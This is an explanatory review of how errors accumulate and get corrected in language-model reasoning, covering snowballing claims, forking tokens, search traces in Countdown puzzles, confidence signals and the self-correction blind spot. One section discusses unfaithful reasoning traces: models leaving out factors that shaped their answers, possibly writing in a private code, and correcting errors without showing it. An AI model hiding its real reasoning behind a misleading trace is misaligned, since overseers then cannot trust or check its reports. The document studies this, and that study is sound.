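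The most effective remedy was prompting the models to think step by step before answering. They then solved all the senator questions and got at most 10% of the prime questions and 30% of the flight questions wrong. Errors in the reasoning could still lead to more errors. In about 95% of the cases where GPT-4 failed with this prompt, it made false claims that it could recognize as false when asked separately. Raising the temperature made little difference. Zhang and colleagues also suggested training models on wrong solutions followed by an admission and a correction, which resembles what reasoning models now write.

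More recently, *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) measured snowballing in longer factual texts by comparing how often claims were unsupported after an unsupported claim and after a supported one. In the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported if the previous one was. In the 8-billion-parameter model, it was 1.71 times as likely. Between the smaller model and the larger one, the chance of an unsupported claim after a supported one fell from 74% to 29%.

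Chakrabarti's conclusion that bigger models snowball faster holds only relative to their lower starting point. Multiplying the figures shows that the chance of an unsupported claim after another one also fell as models got bigger, from about 80% to about 50%. The same pattern holds over a whole response. On one set of questions, the share of unsupported claims rose from 11% at the start to about 28% at the end for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, an increase of 153%, and from 63% to about 72% for the smallest, an increase of only 14%.

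Two neighboring claims can also both be wrong because they concern the same obscure topic, without one causing the other. An intervention gives better evidence of a causal link. Chakrabarti compared a weaker model's predictions with a stronger model's, then adjusted the weaker model's token probabilities to avoid tokens on which the two disagreed unusually strongly. In six models from three families, this removed 35% to 74% of the unsupported claims in the rest of the response. When the adjustment applied only to the tokens between two unsupported claims, it prevented 21% to 60% of the second claims. A false claim in the prefix therefore doesn't make the next one inevitable. But the adjustment relies on a stronger model, so it doesn't show that the weaker one could avoid the errors unaided.

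### Why a few tokens decide the outcome

LeCun's formula gives every token the same chance of ruining a text. Arbuzov and colleagues argue that only a small number of key tokens matter much, such as facts, logical connectives and changes of topic. Grammar and the surrounding text largely determine the rest. If k of the n tokens are key, their model is

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_other)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

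The outcome then depends on how k grows with length. The following figures assume that a key token is wrong 1% of the time and that the other tokens are never wrong:

| Number of key tokens | 500 tokens | 5,000 tokens | 50,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 0.7% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 9% of tokens | 64% | 1% | under 0.1% |
| Square root of the length | 80% | 49% | 11% |
| Always 45 | 64% | 64% | 64% |

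Arbuzov and colleagues expect k to grow more slowly than the text, or to stop growing at some point. But the main measurement they cite is that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend strongly on distant context. If that share is constant, the decay is slower but still exponential. They describe their model as a synthesis of other work and have not fitted it to data, so the more optimistic rows remain conjecture.

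The argument that errors cluster is stronger. Once a key token sends the text in a wrong direction, the following tokens tend to be consistent with it, so wrong tokens come in runs. Suppose a model writes 500-token texts with five wrong tokens each on average. If the errors are independent, 0.7% of texts contain none. If they come in runs of 50, there is one run per ten texts, and about 90% of texts contain no error. For the same total number of errors, clustering makes an error more harmful to the text it occurs in but leaves more texts without any.

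In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) looked for such turning points in GPT-3.5, now an old model. They had it write an answer, then resampled the rest of the text from each position, much as Zur and colleagues later did. At each position they tried other probable tokens as well as the one the model had written. They then used a statistical test to look for positions where the distribution of answers changed abruptly.

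They found many such forking tokens. If a model asked for the British head of state writes "The current year is 2021", it goes on to name Queen Elizabeth, but if it writes "2024", it names King Charles. In another question, the most likely outcome was the correct answer, Robin Tunney, until the 34th token, where it suddenly switched to a wrong answer, Mia Sara. The token "loss" in Zur and colleagues' algebra problem is another example.

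Some forks occurred at punctuation marks or at the choice between "that" and "who". Neither word is an error, but the final answer can depend on which one the model samples. Checking whether each token is correct therefore does not always identify the harmful one.

In *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analyzed reasoning traces in a similar way. They used a small, 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model and math competition problems. They split each trace into steps at the blank lines and had Gemini 3 Pro judge whether each step was valid, and people checked its judgments. A failure onset is a point where an invalid step follows a valid one.

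More than 85% of these onsets fell in the first 30% of the trace. In 43.5% of the traces, only one step was invalid. The later steps could count as valid because they followed logically from the wrong one. Incorrect traces were also much longer than correct ones, and most of the extra length came after the onset.

When a model keeps writing because it has gone wrong, the extra length makes its error look earlier as a share of the trace. An error at token 2,000 is 40% of the way through a 5,000-token trace but only 20% of the way through a 10,000-token one. The finding therefore shows that a long stretch of text usually follows the error, but not necessarily that the opening steps are the most error-prone.

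The model's uncertainty about the next token, measured as entropy, rose sharply at the onsets. Zhu and colleagues used this in a method called GUARD. When entropy is unusually high at the start of a step, GUARD writes three short continuations, two of which begin with "Wait," or "Let me reconsider:", and keeps the one with the lowest average entropy. This raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on eight benchmarks from 51.3% to 59.8%. But GUARD also ends the reasoning if the model writes "Wait" close to the length limit. Without that rule, the score was only 53.0%, which suggests that much of the gain depends on stopping the model before it reaches the limit.

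Zhu and colleagues also cut failed traces just before the first invalid step and let the model continue several times from there. In more than 20% of cases, at least one new continuation reached the correct answer, so the model could solve these problems from the same prefix but had sampled a bad step. In the other cases, the problem may have been too hard for such a small model, or a few more attempts might have succeeded. The cut also removes the invalid step, whereas a model that continues its own trace has to find the solution with the error still in its context.

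## How a reasoning trace tries alternatives without deleting anything

After a reasoning model writes a bad step, it can write that the step failed, restate the position it started from, and try something else. Number puzzles are a clear example because a reader can check every step.

### A Countdown puzzle step by step

In Countdown, a player combines given numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to reach a target. Suppose the numbers are 3, 7, 8 and 10, the target is 49, and the player must use each number exactly once. Each step replaces two numbers with their result. If the larger number always comes first in a subtraction or division, the first step has 6 pairs and 4 operations, or 24 choices. The second step has 12 choices and the third has 4, so there are 24 × 12 × 4 = 1,152 possible sequences of steps.

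A model that answers directly has to write the whole expression from left to right. After "7 ×", the puzzle is still solvable, since 7 × 8 − 10 + 3 = 49. If the next token is "10", the puzzle becomes unsolvable because no combination of 70, 3 and 8 makes 49. The closest is 70 − 3 × 8 = 46. The model must then either give a wrong answer or write a correction into the answer itself.

If the model writes a reasoning trace first, the same slip costs it a few lines:

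| Text the model appends | Numbers now available | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 7 × 10 = 70. | 70, 3, 8 | First attempt |
| 70 − 8 − 3 = 59. 70 − 3 × 8 = 46. | none | Two ways to finish, both wrong |
| So 70 is a dead end. | none | Rejection |
| Back to 3, 7, 8, 10. | 3, 7, 8, 10 | Return to the start |
| 7 × 8 = 56. | 56, 3, 10 | Second attempt |
| 56 − 10 = 46. | 46, 3 | |
| 46 + 3 = 49. | 49 | Target reached |
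| Answer: 7 × 8 − 10 + 3 | | Final answer |

At the start of the second attempt, the model has again written "7 ×" and again has to choose between 8 and 10. But the prefix is now longer, so the two choices have different probabilities:

p(10 | puzzle, "7 ×") and p(10 | puzzle, failed attempt, "7 ×")

Training can make a model much less likely to repeat a failed attempt when the record of the failure stays in the prefix. If that record lowered the probability of a repeat from 0.5 to 0.05, a program that deleted the failed attempt and sampled again from the old prefix would bring the probability back to 0.5. The drawback of keeping the failed branch is that the number 70 remains visible to every later position, and nothing in the generation loop marks it as void.

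Restating the numbers also helps. Without the line "Back to 3, 7, 8, 10", the most recent set of numbers in the text would be 70, 3 and 8, so the model would have to find the original numbers in the prompt and leave out the 70. With that line, it can copy the original numbers from nearby text.

The model writes "dead end" without fully checking the branch. There are 12 × 4 = 48 ways to finish from 70, 3 and 8, and the trace shows only two of them. The model is right here because all 48 miss the target, but in another puzzle it might give up a branch that contained the solution.

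Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, had ordinary search programs write out their work in a similar but stricter form. Each position gets a label that works like a memory address, and the program returns to an earlier position by writing its label and restating its numbers. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) gives an example in this format, making 10 from 2, 3 and 5. The search starts with 2 × 5 = 10, which has the right value but leaves the 3 unused. It tries 3 + 10 and 10 − 3, returns to the start, fails again with 2 × 3 = 6, and then finds 2 + 3 = 5 and 5 + 5 = 10. All eight of its calculations stay in the text, including the six from failed branches.

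### Enumeration and backtracking

In the trace for 49, the model backtracks: it adopts 70, finds that it fails and returns to an earlier point. It could instead have enumerated, writing out several candidates before settling on one: "7 × 8 = 56, 7 × 10 = 70, 8 × 10 = 80. 56 is closest to 49, so try that." The number 70 appears in both traces, but in the second it is only an option, so the model has no error to detect or take back.

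Backtracking works only if the model detects that a branch has failed. If it never writes that 70 is a dead end, it continues from 70. Enumeration needs a way to compare candidates, and it uses extra tokens even when the first candidate is right. Comparing candidates by closeness to the target works in this puzzle, but it is only a rule of thumb.

The search programs behind Stream of Search use both depth-first search, which follows one branch until it fails and then returns, and breadth-first search, which writes out several options at each level before going deeper. One sample trace makes 18 from 74, 24, 36 and 44. It lists five first steps and five continuations of each before reaching 30 − 12 = 18, for a total of 31 calculations to find a three-step solution. Gandhi and colleagues report that such traces can reach 60,000 tokens with five starting numbers.

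Traces from reasoning models mix the two methods, and the mix depends on the task. In *ARBOR*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) analyzed traces from Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model with 8 billion parameters. In the 24 Game, which is Countdown with four numbers and a fixed target of 24, the model tried one combination after another from the same starting numbers and changed direction about every seven steps. In one step it wrote "For example, 3*8, 4*6, 12+12, etc.", which lists three ways to reach 24. In logic puzzles about who lives in which house, it followed long chains of deductions and changed direction only about every 40 steps.

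Certain words often mark these changes of direction. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, names "wait" and "alternatively" as typical signs that the model is reconsidering. The words do not show whether the change was a good idea, since only about half of the switches marked by such words in Li and colleagues' traces left a branch that could no longer lead to a solution.

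### Why the final answer can be clean

The model generates the final answer as new text conditioned on the whole trace, so it can write "7 × 8 − 10 + 3" without mentioning 70, as a person can copy out a solution after working on scrap paper.

Training encourages this division between reasoning and answer. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) describes the template for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of DeepSeek-R1. The model writes its reasoning between two markers and its answer after them. It receives one reward for a correct answer and another for following the format.

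A model can find a correct solution during its search and still give a wrong final answer, because it samples the answer's tokens as it samples any others. Li and colleagues studied traces from the 24 Game that ended in a wrong answer or ran out of tokens. In 31% of these traces, the model had written a complete correct solution at some point. Just over half of this group then gave a wrong answer, and about a third reached the token limit while still searching or checking.

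### The trace as stored state

*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) compares a language model to a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds, the person's memory resets to what it was when they entered the room. Between resets, they can read the board and add one word. To solve a long problem, they must write down whatever they will need later.

A language model is in a similar position, because each pass through the network can do only a limited amount of computation. Writing down results lets the model build on earlier passes and solve problems that are too long for a single pass.

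In computing, a process's state is the information it needs to continue. For the Countdown trace, this includes the starting numbers, the branches already ruled out, the numbers now available and the calculations that produced them. The line "Back to 3, 7, 8, 10" is useful as state, even though it contains no reasoning.

Levy and colleagues argue that a trace works as state without being a faithful explanation, meaning an accurate account of the computation that led to the answer. They illustrate this with the Catalan numbers, which begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. A program can compute each number from all the earlier ones:

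42 = 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1

The program needs only the sequence 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 to produce 42, but the sequence does not show how the program did so. Another program might compute two numbers at a time and write down only the second. A third might add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 when reading, so its record would be 11, 11, 12, 15, 24. All three would give the right answer, but a reader who took the third record literally would misunderstand it.

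A reasoning trace can mislead in the same ways. The model may compare several products within one pass and write down only "7 × 10". It may also use a phrase such as "let me reconsider" in a way that doesn't match its ordinary meaning. As evidence that traces are unfaithful, Levy and colleagues cite studies in which models left out factors that had influenced their answers, and others in which models trained to write irrelevant traces still answered correctly.

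The example with the added 10 shows only that models could use a private code. Levy and colleagues consider it plausible that training on ordinary language pushes models to use words in their usual sense. In arithmetic puzzles, the literal content does seem to matter. Li and colleagues traced final answers in the 24 Game back to the calculations they rested on, and found an invalid calculation behind 65% of the wrong answers and 1% of the correct ones. This is a correlation, but we would expect it if the model builds its answer from the results it has written. A reader can reasonably treat "7 × 8 = 56" as a stored result that later tokens use. The sentence "70 is a dead end" is weaker evidence of how the model came to reject 70.

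### When listing candidates helps

Writing more candidates helps only if the model can distinguish right ones from wrong ones. Suppose the model produces candidates until a check accepts one. Each candidate is right with probability p, and the check accepts a right candidate with probability a and a wrong one with probability b.

Each candidate then has three possible outcomes. It is right and accepted with probability pa, wrong and accepted with probability (1 − p)b, and otherwise rejected. If candidates are independent of one another, a rejection simply leads to another draw with the same probabilities. The first accepted candidate is therefore right with probability

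P(right) = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

With p = 0.2 and a = 0.9, the result depends on b as follows:

| Wrong candidates accepted (b) | First accepted candidate is right | Average number of candidates | Right answer within 10 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20% | 1.1 | 20% |
| 0.1 | 69% | 3.8 | 66% |
| 0.01 | 96% | 5.3 | 84% |

In the first row, the check accepts right and wrong candidates equally often, so the model might as well have given its first guess. Writing the formula in terms of odds shows what matters:

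P(right) / P(wrong) = p / (1 − p) × a / b

Passing the check multiplies the odds that a candidate is right by a/b. Halving both a and b leaves the accuracy of the accepted answer unchanged, but the model then needs twice as many candidates on average. A check that rejects many right answers therefore uses more tokens, while one that accepts wrong answers reduces accuracy. Harder problems need a check that accepts fewer wrong answers. If only one candidate in a hundred is right and a is still 0.9, the accepted answer is right 8% of the time with b = 0.1 and 48% of the time with b = 0.01.

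In Countdown, a careful check is easy, but it must confirm both that the expression equals the target and that it uses every given number. For example, 7 × (10 − 3) equals the target of 49 but leaves out the 8, so a model that checks only the value will accept it. The next section covers how reliably models check their own work in general.

The formula assumes that the candidates are independent and that the check's result depends only on whether a candidate is right. Neither assumption is quite true within one trace. A model with its failed attempts in context may avoid repeating them, so it can need fewer attempts. With five possible candidates, one of them right, and a perfect check, a model that never repeats itself needs three attempts on average, while one that picks at random each time needs five.

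A check can miss errors that it shares with the candidates. If the model has misread the target as 46, it will produce expressions that equal 46, and its check will accept them. The formula also has to be applied to one problem at a time, because an average can hide errors that recur on every attempt. A model with an average p of 0.2 might get a fifth of the problems right on every attempt and never get the others right. Extra candidates would then be useless, however good the check, because p would be 0 or 1 for each problem.

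### Where the habit comes from

Text written by people mostly presents finished solutions and leaves out the failed attempts. One way to teach a model to search is to train it on records that include them. In *Beyond A\**, Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) did this with A\*, a standard algorithm for finding shortest paths. A\* keeps a list of positions it could explore next and always picks the one with the lowest sum of the distance so far and the estimated distance to the goal. The researchers logged every position A\* added to the list or explored, including those on failed paths, and put the finished plan at the end. They trained small transformers from scratch on these logs and trained others on the plans alone.

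The logs made the output ten to a hundred times longer, but the models trained on them found shortest paths through mazes more often, especially when training data was scarce. For more than 90% of the test mazes, they reproduced a log of thousands of tokens without an error. Even if each log had only 1,000 tokens, the error rate under LeCun's formula would be at most about one in 9,500 tokens. Long autoregressive texts can therefore be almost free of errors when the rules for the next token are exact.

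In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares, the advantage was smaller. Models with 45 million parameters found an optimal solution to 87% of the puzzles after training on plans alone and 91% after training on logs. The researchers then had the log-trained model generate many traces, kept short ones that ended in an optimal plan, and trained the model on those. After three rounds, the model, called Searchformer, solved 94% optimally. Its traces were 26.8% shorter than those of the A\* program it first learned from.

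For Stream of Search, Gandhi and colleagues trained a 250-million-parameter model on 500,000 written-out Countdown searches, of which only 57% reached the target. It solved 51% of new problems, while an identical model trained on 500,000 correct solutions without any search solved 26%, so the search traces were better training material despite containing far fewer correct answers. The researchers present this as a reply to LeCun's argument about accumulating errors, since the model learns what to do after a wrong step.

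Reinforcement learning can produce similar behavior without example searches. DeepSeek-R1-Zero started as a base model, one trained only to predict text, and was rewarded for correct answers in the required format. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, the model came to check its work, reconsider steps and explore other strategies without being told to. Its responses also grew longer during training. But its traces were hard to read and mixed languages. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that the developers therefore trained the main model first on thousands of readable, conversational examples and then with further rounds of reinforcement learning and supervised training.

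Reinforcement learning strengthens what a model already does in its successful attempts, so it can't strengthen backtracking in a model that never backtracks. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, tested this on Countdown with two base models of 3 billion parameters. Both started with similarly low scores and received the same training, but Qwen-2.5-3B reached about 60% accuracy and Llama-3.2-3B about 30%. Before training, Qwen already checked results and backtracked much more often than Llama.

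Two models can differ in many ways, so the researchers also changed Llama's search habits directly. They trained it on about 1,000 example traces that contained backtracking and other search habits, then repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama now matched Qwen, even when all the example traces ended in wrong answers. When the examples contained no reasoning, or only filler tokens of the same length, Llama stayed at 30% to 35%. The gain therefore came from the pattern of the reasoning, not from correct answers or extra length. This is also consistent with the view that the trace serves as state, because fixed filler cannot store which branches have failed.

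Early in training, Qwen wrote explicit checks such as "8\*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it often tried one expression after another until one worked, without commenting on the failures. A trace can therefore contain a search even if the model never writes "wait" or "dead end". The experiment tested only small models on one type of puzzle, and the researchers expect other habits to help on other tasks.

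### Is it search or an imitation of search?

Yang, Zhu and colleagues object in *Step Back to Leap Forward* that models trained on written-out searches imitate them only superficially. They argue that a search program can change its current state, whereas a language model has to treat its earlier tokens as fixed history. They expect this to cause loops, invalid steps and needlessly long output. In their method, the model writes a special token when it recognizes a bad step, and a program then returns to the text before that step.

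A search does not need to overwrite anything. An accountant who finds a wrong entry in a ledger adds a correcting entry, and the balance comes out right although the mistake is still on the page. Similarly, a model can search in a text that only grows, as long as it takes its current position from the latest valid entry. A program that overwrites old states saves space and cannot confuse them with new ones, but the model's procedure is still a real search.

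The trained models also improved on the searches they learned from. Searchformer came to use fewer steps than the algorithm it was trained on. After further training on correctness, the Stream of Search models solved about 4% of a set of problems that none of the original search programs could solve. In the 2025 experiment with Qwen and Llama, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and checking in models that already did both, and their accuracy rose. Yang and colleagues still cite this experiment as further evidence that reinforcement learning cannot improve a base model's ability to search.

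The complaint about length is better supported. Yang and colleagues compared their method, which deletes failed steps, with Searchformer's written-out search on 30-by-30 mazes, using the same base model and data. Both found the right path about 88% of the time, but Searchformer's method used 7,953 tokens on average, while theirs used 395, about a twentieth as many.

### Errors in keeping track of the search

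Since nothing enforces a rejection, a model can lose track of its own search. Li and colleagues developed ARBOR to find out how often this happens. A language model first classifies each step of a trace, for example as a new result, a check or a rejection. An ordinary program then builds a tree of the search so far and works out whether a solution is still reachable from each point. It reports eleven kinds of failure. The table gives their costs for nearly 12,000 Qwen3-8B traces from the 24 Game, the logic puzzles and a set of planning problems:

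| Failure | What the model does | Tokens in these steps | Tokens affected | Odds ratio for a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-derivation | Works out a result it already has | 1.0% | 0.3% | 0.98 |
| Derive-after-prune | Continues from an idea it has rejected | 1.0% | 0.4% | 0.66 |
| Redundant re-verification | Repeats a check though nothing has changed | 1.2% | 0.3% | 0.37 |
| Subgoal churn | Sets the same subgoal again without progress | 0.2% | 0.3% | 1.28 |
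| Branch abandonment | Leaves a branch that could still succeed | 0.3% | 20.8% | 1.07 |
| Subgoal abandonment | Drops a subgoal it could still achieve | 0.06% | 46.7% | 1.24 |
| Post-answer attempt | Keeps searching after finding a correct solution | 0.2% | 0.7% | 0.08 |
| Premature finalization | Gives an answer that contradicts its results or the task | 0.04% | 4.9% | 10.12 |
| Infeasible derivation | Writes a result that does not follow | 1.2% | 2.6% | 2.90 |
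| False rejection | Rejects a good branch for a false reason | 0.2% | 37.5% | 0.87 |
| False verdict | Records the wrong outcome of a check | 0.4% | 0.4% | 1.70 |

"Tokens affected" is the typical share of a trace that one failure influences, such as the detour before the model returns to a branch it abandoned. An odds ratio above 1 means the failure is more common in traces with wrong answers than in traces of the same length with correct ones. The ratio for premature finalization is high (10.12) largely because giving a wrong final answer counts as an instance. The ratio for post-answer attempts is very low for a similar reason, since they can occur only after the model has found a correct solution.

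Derive-after-prune means returning to an idea after rejecting it, so its frequency is a direct test of whether rejections hold. In the 24 Game, it occurred in 82% of traces, about 2.6 times per 100 steps. The model had typically rejected the idea 79 steps earlier, and in 96.5% of cases it didn't write that it was reopening it. Sometimes the gap was much shorter. With the numbers 2, 2, 3 and 3, the model tried (3 × 2) × (3 + 2), got 30 and rejected it. Three steps later, it proposed (2 × 3) × (2 + 3) and got 30 again.

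Such repeats waste few tokens and are not linked to more wrong answers. Wrongly rejecting a good branch does far more harm. In the 24 Game, the model returned to only 18% of the branches it had wrongly rejected, compared with 71% of those it had merely abandoned. A written rejection thus seems to influence later tokens, even though it doesn't determine them.

Most of a trace's length comes from ordinary exploration. In 24 Game traces, 64% of the tokens belonged to steps that the final answer did not depend on, even when that answer was correct, and the share rose to 82% when it was wrong. Li and colleagues also examined 441 traces that had reached the token limit on problems the model solved in another attempt. Removing every step with a failure would have saved enough tokens to finish only 2% of them. The others ran out of tokens mainly because the model was exploring branches that could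 not succeed but that it had not yet ruled out.

These counts are approximate. Four researchers reviewed a sample and confirmed 63% of the failures that ARBOR had flagged, but only about a third of the abandoned branches and subgoals. All the traces come from Qwen3 models, which are small by current standards. Continuing from rejected ideas was the only failure that became rarer with each increase in size from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters.

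## How a model detects its own errors while writing

A model backtracks only when rejecting the last step becomes more probable than continuing from it. In the Countdown trace, "So 70 is a dead end" had to be more probable than another calculation with 70. This requires the network's internal states to contain some sign of a problem, and that sign has to raise the probability of a token such as "Wait". The model then has to find the step that caused the problem. It can succeed at one of these stages and still fail at the next.

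### An internal measure of confidence

In reinforcement learning, the value of a state is the reward an agent can expect from that state onward. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked for a similar internal estimate in Qwen3-8B of whether the model's current approach will work.

To find it, they needed text in which the prospects change at a known token. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 300 conversations of a guessing game, in which an assistant rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", and the user replies only +1 or −1. At some point the assistant discovers the rule, and from then on it succeeds at the first try. One paragraph written after the discovery reads "I just ate a sandwich – and I absolutely loved it." The text satisfies the rule only once the dash is there. The researchers took the average of the network's states after the dash,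 subtracted the average before it, and averaged this difference over all conversations:

v = average of (mean state after − mean state before)

The vector v is the value axis. A new text's score is how closely its states point in the direction of v. On 25 rules not used to build the axis, the score separated the tokens before and after success with an AUROC above 0.95. AUROC is the probability that a random example of one kind scores higher than a random example of the other, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But tokens after the dash also come later in the paragraph, so this test can't fully separate success from position, and the results on other tasks are better evidence.

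The model solved 455 AIME problems ten times each. Traces that contained a phrase such as "Wait" or "Actually" had lower scores than traces of similar length without one, and the score dropped sharply just before the phrase. To test whether the signal affects what the model writes, Jiang and colleagues steered the model by adding a multiple of v to the states in one layer during generation. Backtracking became rarer when they steered toward high value and more common when they steered toward low value. Steering also changed how often the model predicted that a partial solution would turn out correct. The effect reversed when they asked whether the solution would turn out incorrect, so v is not just a direction for the word "yes".

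The axis measures confidence, which is not the same as correctness. On the AIME problems, the score predicted whether the model would call its own answer correct, with an AUROC above 0.75. In 225 programming problems, correct code tended to score higher than altered code. But the difference was largest when the researchers shuffled the lines or shortened variable names to single letters, and smaller for real bugs and syntax errors. Renaming variables doesn't break a program, so the score seems to depend partly on how orderly the code looks.

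Further training can also shift the signal. Jiang and colleagues trained copies of the model to prefer a certain word, such as "grapefruit", and the word's score rose. When they then told these models to use the word in function and variable names, the models wrote shorter code with fewer comments, as they did when steered toward high value. A model can therefore become more confident for reasons unrelated to its solution. If it is confident in a wrong step, this signal will not prompt it to backtrack.

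### Corrections that never appear in the trace

A model can also recover from an error without writing that it found one. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, planted arithmetic errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 in reasoning traces and let the models continue. They checked the conclusion of the trace and the final answer separately. In one example, the error carried through the trace to a conclusion of $20, but the model's final answer was $18, which was correct.

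Three DeepSeek-R1 models with 8 to 32 billion parameters corrected the error without showing the correction in the trace in 55% to 78% of grade-school word problems and 41% to 59% of harder math problems. They corrected it within the trace in less than 6% of the word problems. Qwen3-4B corrected the error openly more often, in 42.7% of the word problems and 81.9% of the harder ones, and made hidden corrections in 20.1% and 10.8%, respectively.

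The effect persisted on new problems that Phan and colleagues had never published, which suggests that it doesn't depend on the models having memorized the answers to these public problems. The models might also have ignored the trace and solved the problem again while writing the answer. To test this, the researchers hid the question, leaving the model only the faulty trace, and in another test they made the answer begin with "Based on my thinking above". Hidden corrections still occurred. This doesn't quite rule out a fresh solution, since a trace usually repeats the numbers from the question and the model could redo the sums from those.

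Phan and colleagues also compared the network's states during these recovered answers with those during answers that followed a correct trace. The average difference, which they call the critique vector, raises the scores of tokens such as "Wait" and "however" in the largest model and "wrongly" and "Nope" in Qwen3-4B. States also differed between answers that recovered and answers that didn't, although both followed faulty traces, which suggests that the vector doesn't merely reflect the presence of a faulty trace. Steering with the vector made the models better at identifying mistakes, and steering against it made them worse.

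Hidden correction is much rarer when the errors are the model's own. In ordinary runs, a wrong trace led to a right answer in at most 1.9% of all cases. Most traces were correct, so a fairer measure is the share of wrong traces that led to a right answer, which ranged from 0% to 11% depending on the model and the problems. Models may correct planted errors more often because they would almost never write something like "3 + 4 = 6" themselves, which makes it easy to recognize, whereas a natural error was probable enough for the model to write it.

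### The effect of the word "Wait"

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested whether models fail to correct errors because they can't or because they don't start a correction. Tsui planted the same error either in the model's own reply or in the user's message. When the reply to "What is the answer of 1 + 1?" already contained "The answer is 3", one model ended its turn without correcting it. When the user's message contained that sentence, the model objected and answered 2.

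The benchmark has 286 trivial questions of this kind, 1,313 word problems with planted reasoning errors, and 448 math solutions with real errors from language models. Tsui measures the difference between the two conditions as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after own error / accuracy after user's error)

Across 14 open-weight models without reasoning training, the average blind spot was 64.5%. This is the relative drop in how often a model reaches the right answer when the error is its own instead of a user's, not the share of its own errors that it leaves uncorrected. For example, a model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error and 28.4% of the time after its own has a blind spot of 64.5%, but fails after 71.6% of its own errors.

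Tsui then added the word "Wait" after the error in the model's reply. This reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, without any training. "But" and "However" also worked, though less well. Some models came close to the accuracy of their reasoning versions, which for Qwen3 are the same models in thinking mode:

| Model | Accuracy after the error | With "Wait" added | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|---|
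| DeepSeek-V3 | 56.7% | 90.2% | 90.8% |
| Phi-4 | 32.5% | 70.1% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.5% | 79.3% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 32.8% | 85.6% | 87.6% |

A continuation that rejects the previous step is much more probable after "Wait" than after "The answer is 3." The models could make the correction but rarely sampled the token that would have led to it.

Changing the speaker has a much smaller effect when the errors are natural. Tsui collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. This is a lower bound on how many they could have corrected, but it suggests that the headline figure depends heavily on errors that are easy to see. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 caught far more of its own false claims, but it judged each claim in isolation.

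### Why the word is missing

Tsui's explanation is that ordinary training data contains almost no corrections. Tsui counted words such as "Wait", "Hold on" and "Alternatively" in the example answers that developers use to train models after their initial training on raw text. In five common collections, the median example contained none of these words, and the example at the 95th percentile contained one. In two collections of traces from reasoning models, the median counts were 30 and 170.

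To test this, Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 short reasoning traces, and its blind spot fell by 76.0%. The test problems were mathematical but more than 98% of the traces were not, so the model probably learned a habit of correcting itself rather than new mathematics. This is good evidence that training data matters, but the traces may also have taught the model other things, such as working in smaller steps.

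Exposure to corrections does not by itself remove the blind spot. The Qwen3 models learned to write reasoning traces and still had a large blind spot with thinking mode switched off. A model with a small blind spot can still be poor at correcting errors. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which learned from 600,000 reasoning traces, had a blind spot of 0.5% on the 448 real solutions, but it reached the right answer only 49% of the time, whether or not the error was its own.

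Tsui also looked for the cause inside two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The models' internal states at the last token of the error differed consistently depending on whether the error was in the user's turn or the model's. Shifting the states toward those for errors in the user's turn led the models to correct more of their own errors, while a random shift of the same size generally didn't. "Wait" barely moves the states in this direction, so it must work in some other way.

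Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, propose a mathematical explanation. They treat an error as a small disturbance in the network's states and multiply together the matrices that carry it from each token to the next. The spectral radius ρ of the product, which is the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, determines whether the disturbance grows or shrinks when the product acts on it repeatedly. They claim that the blind spot occurs exactly when ρ is at least 1, and that a word such as "Wait" restores correction if its relative strength κ satisfies

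κ > (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

The theory predicts a blind spot exactly when ρ is 1 or more, but the right-hand side is then zero or negative, so practically any word would remove the blind spot. Petrova and Vejsiu call the threshold "vacuous" in these cases. They test "Wait" at ρ = 0.95, where their theory predicts no blind spot. Their proof also derives the opposite condition, with κ below the threshold.

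The theory doesn't fit Tsui's experiment either. It assumes that a user's error enters as a fixed token and the model's own error as a disturbance in its states, but Tsui planted both as tokens. The reported measurements are also inconsistent. Petrova and Vejsiu give an average blind spot of 64.5% for four models, but their figures for the individual models (64.2%, 61.5%, 9.8% and 7.4%) average about 36%. The 64.5% matches Tsui's figure for 14 models. The training-data explanation is incomplete but has far better support.

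### Finding the faulty step

After writing "Wait", the model still has to identify which step was wrong. If it restarts from a point after the first error, the new attempt still builds on that error.

*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models with 3 to 120 billion parameters. The models wrote their reasoning one step at a time, with a marker after each step. When an answer was wrong, the model received its numbered steps and had to name the first faulty one. A program then deleted that step and everything after it, and the model continued from there. For comparison, the models also wrote unstructured reasoning and had to quote the faulty passage.

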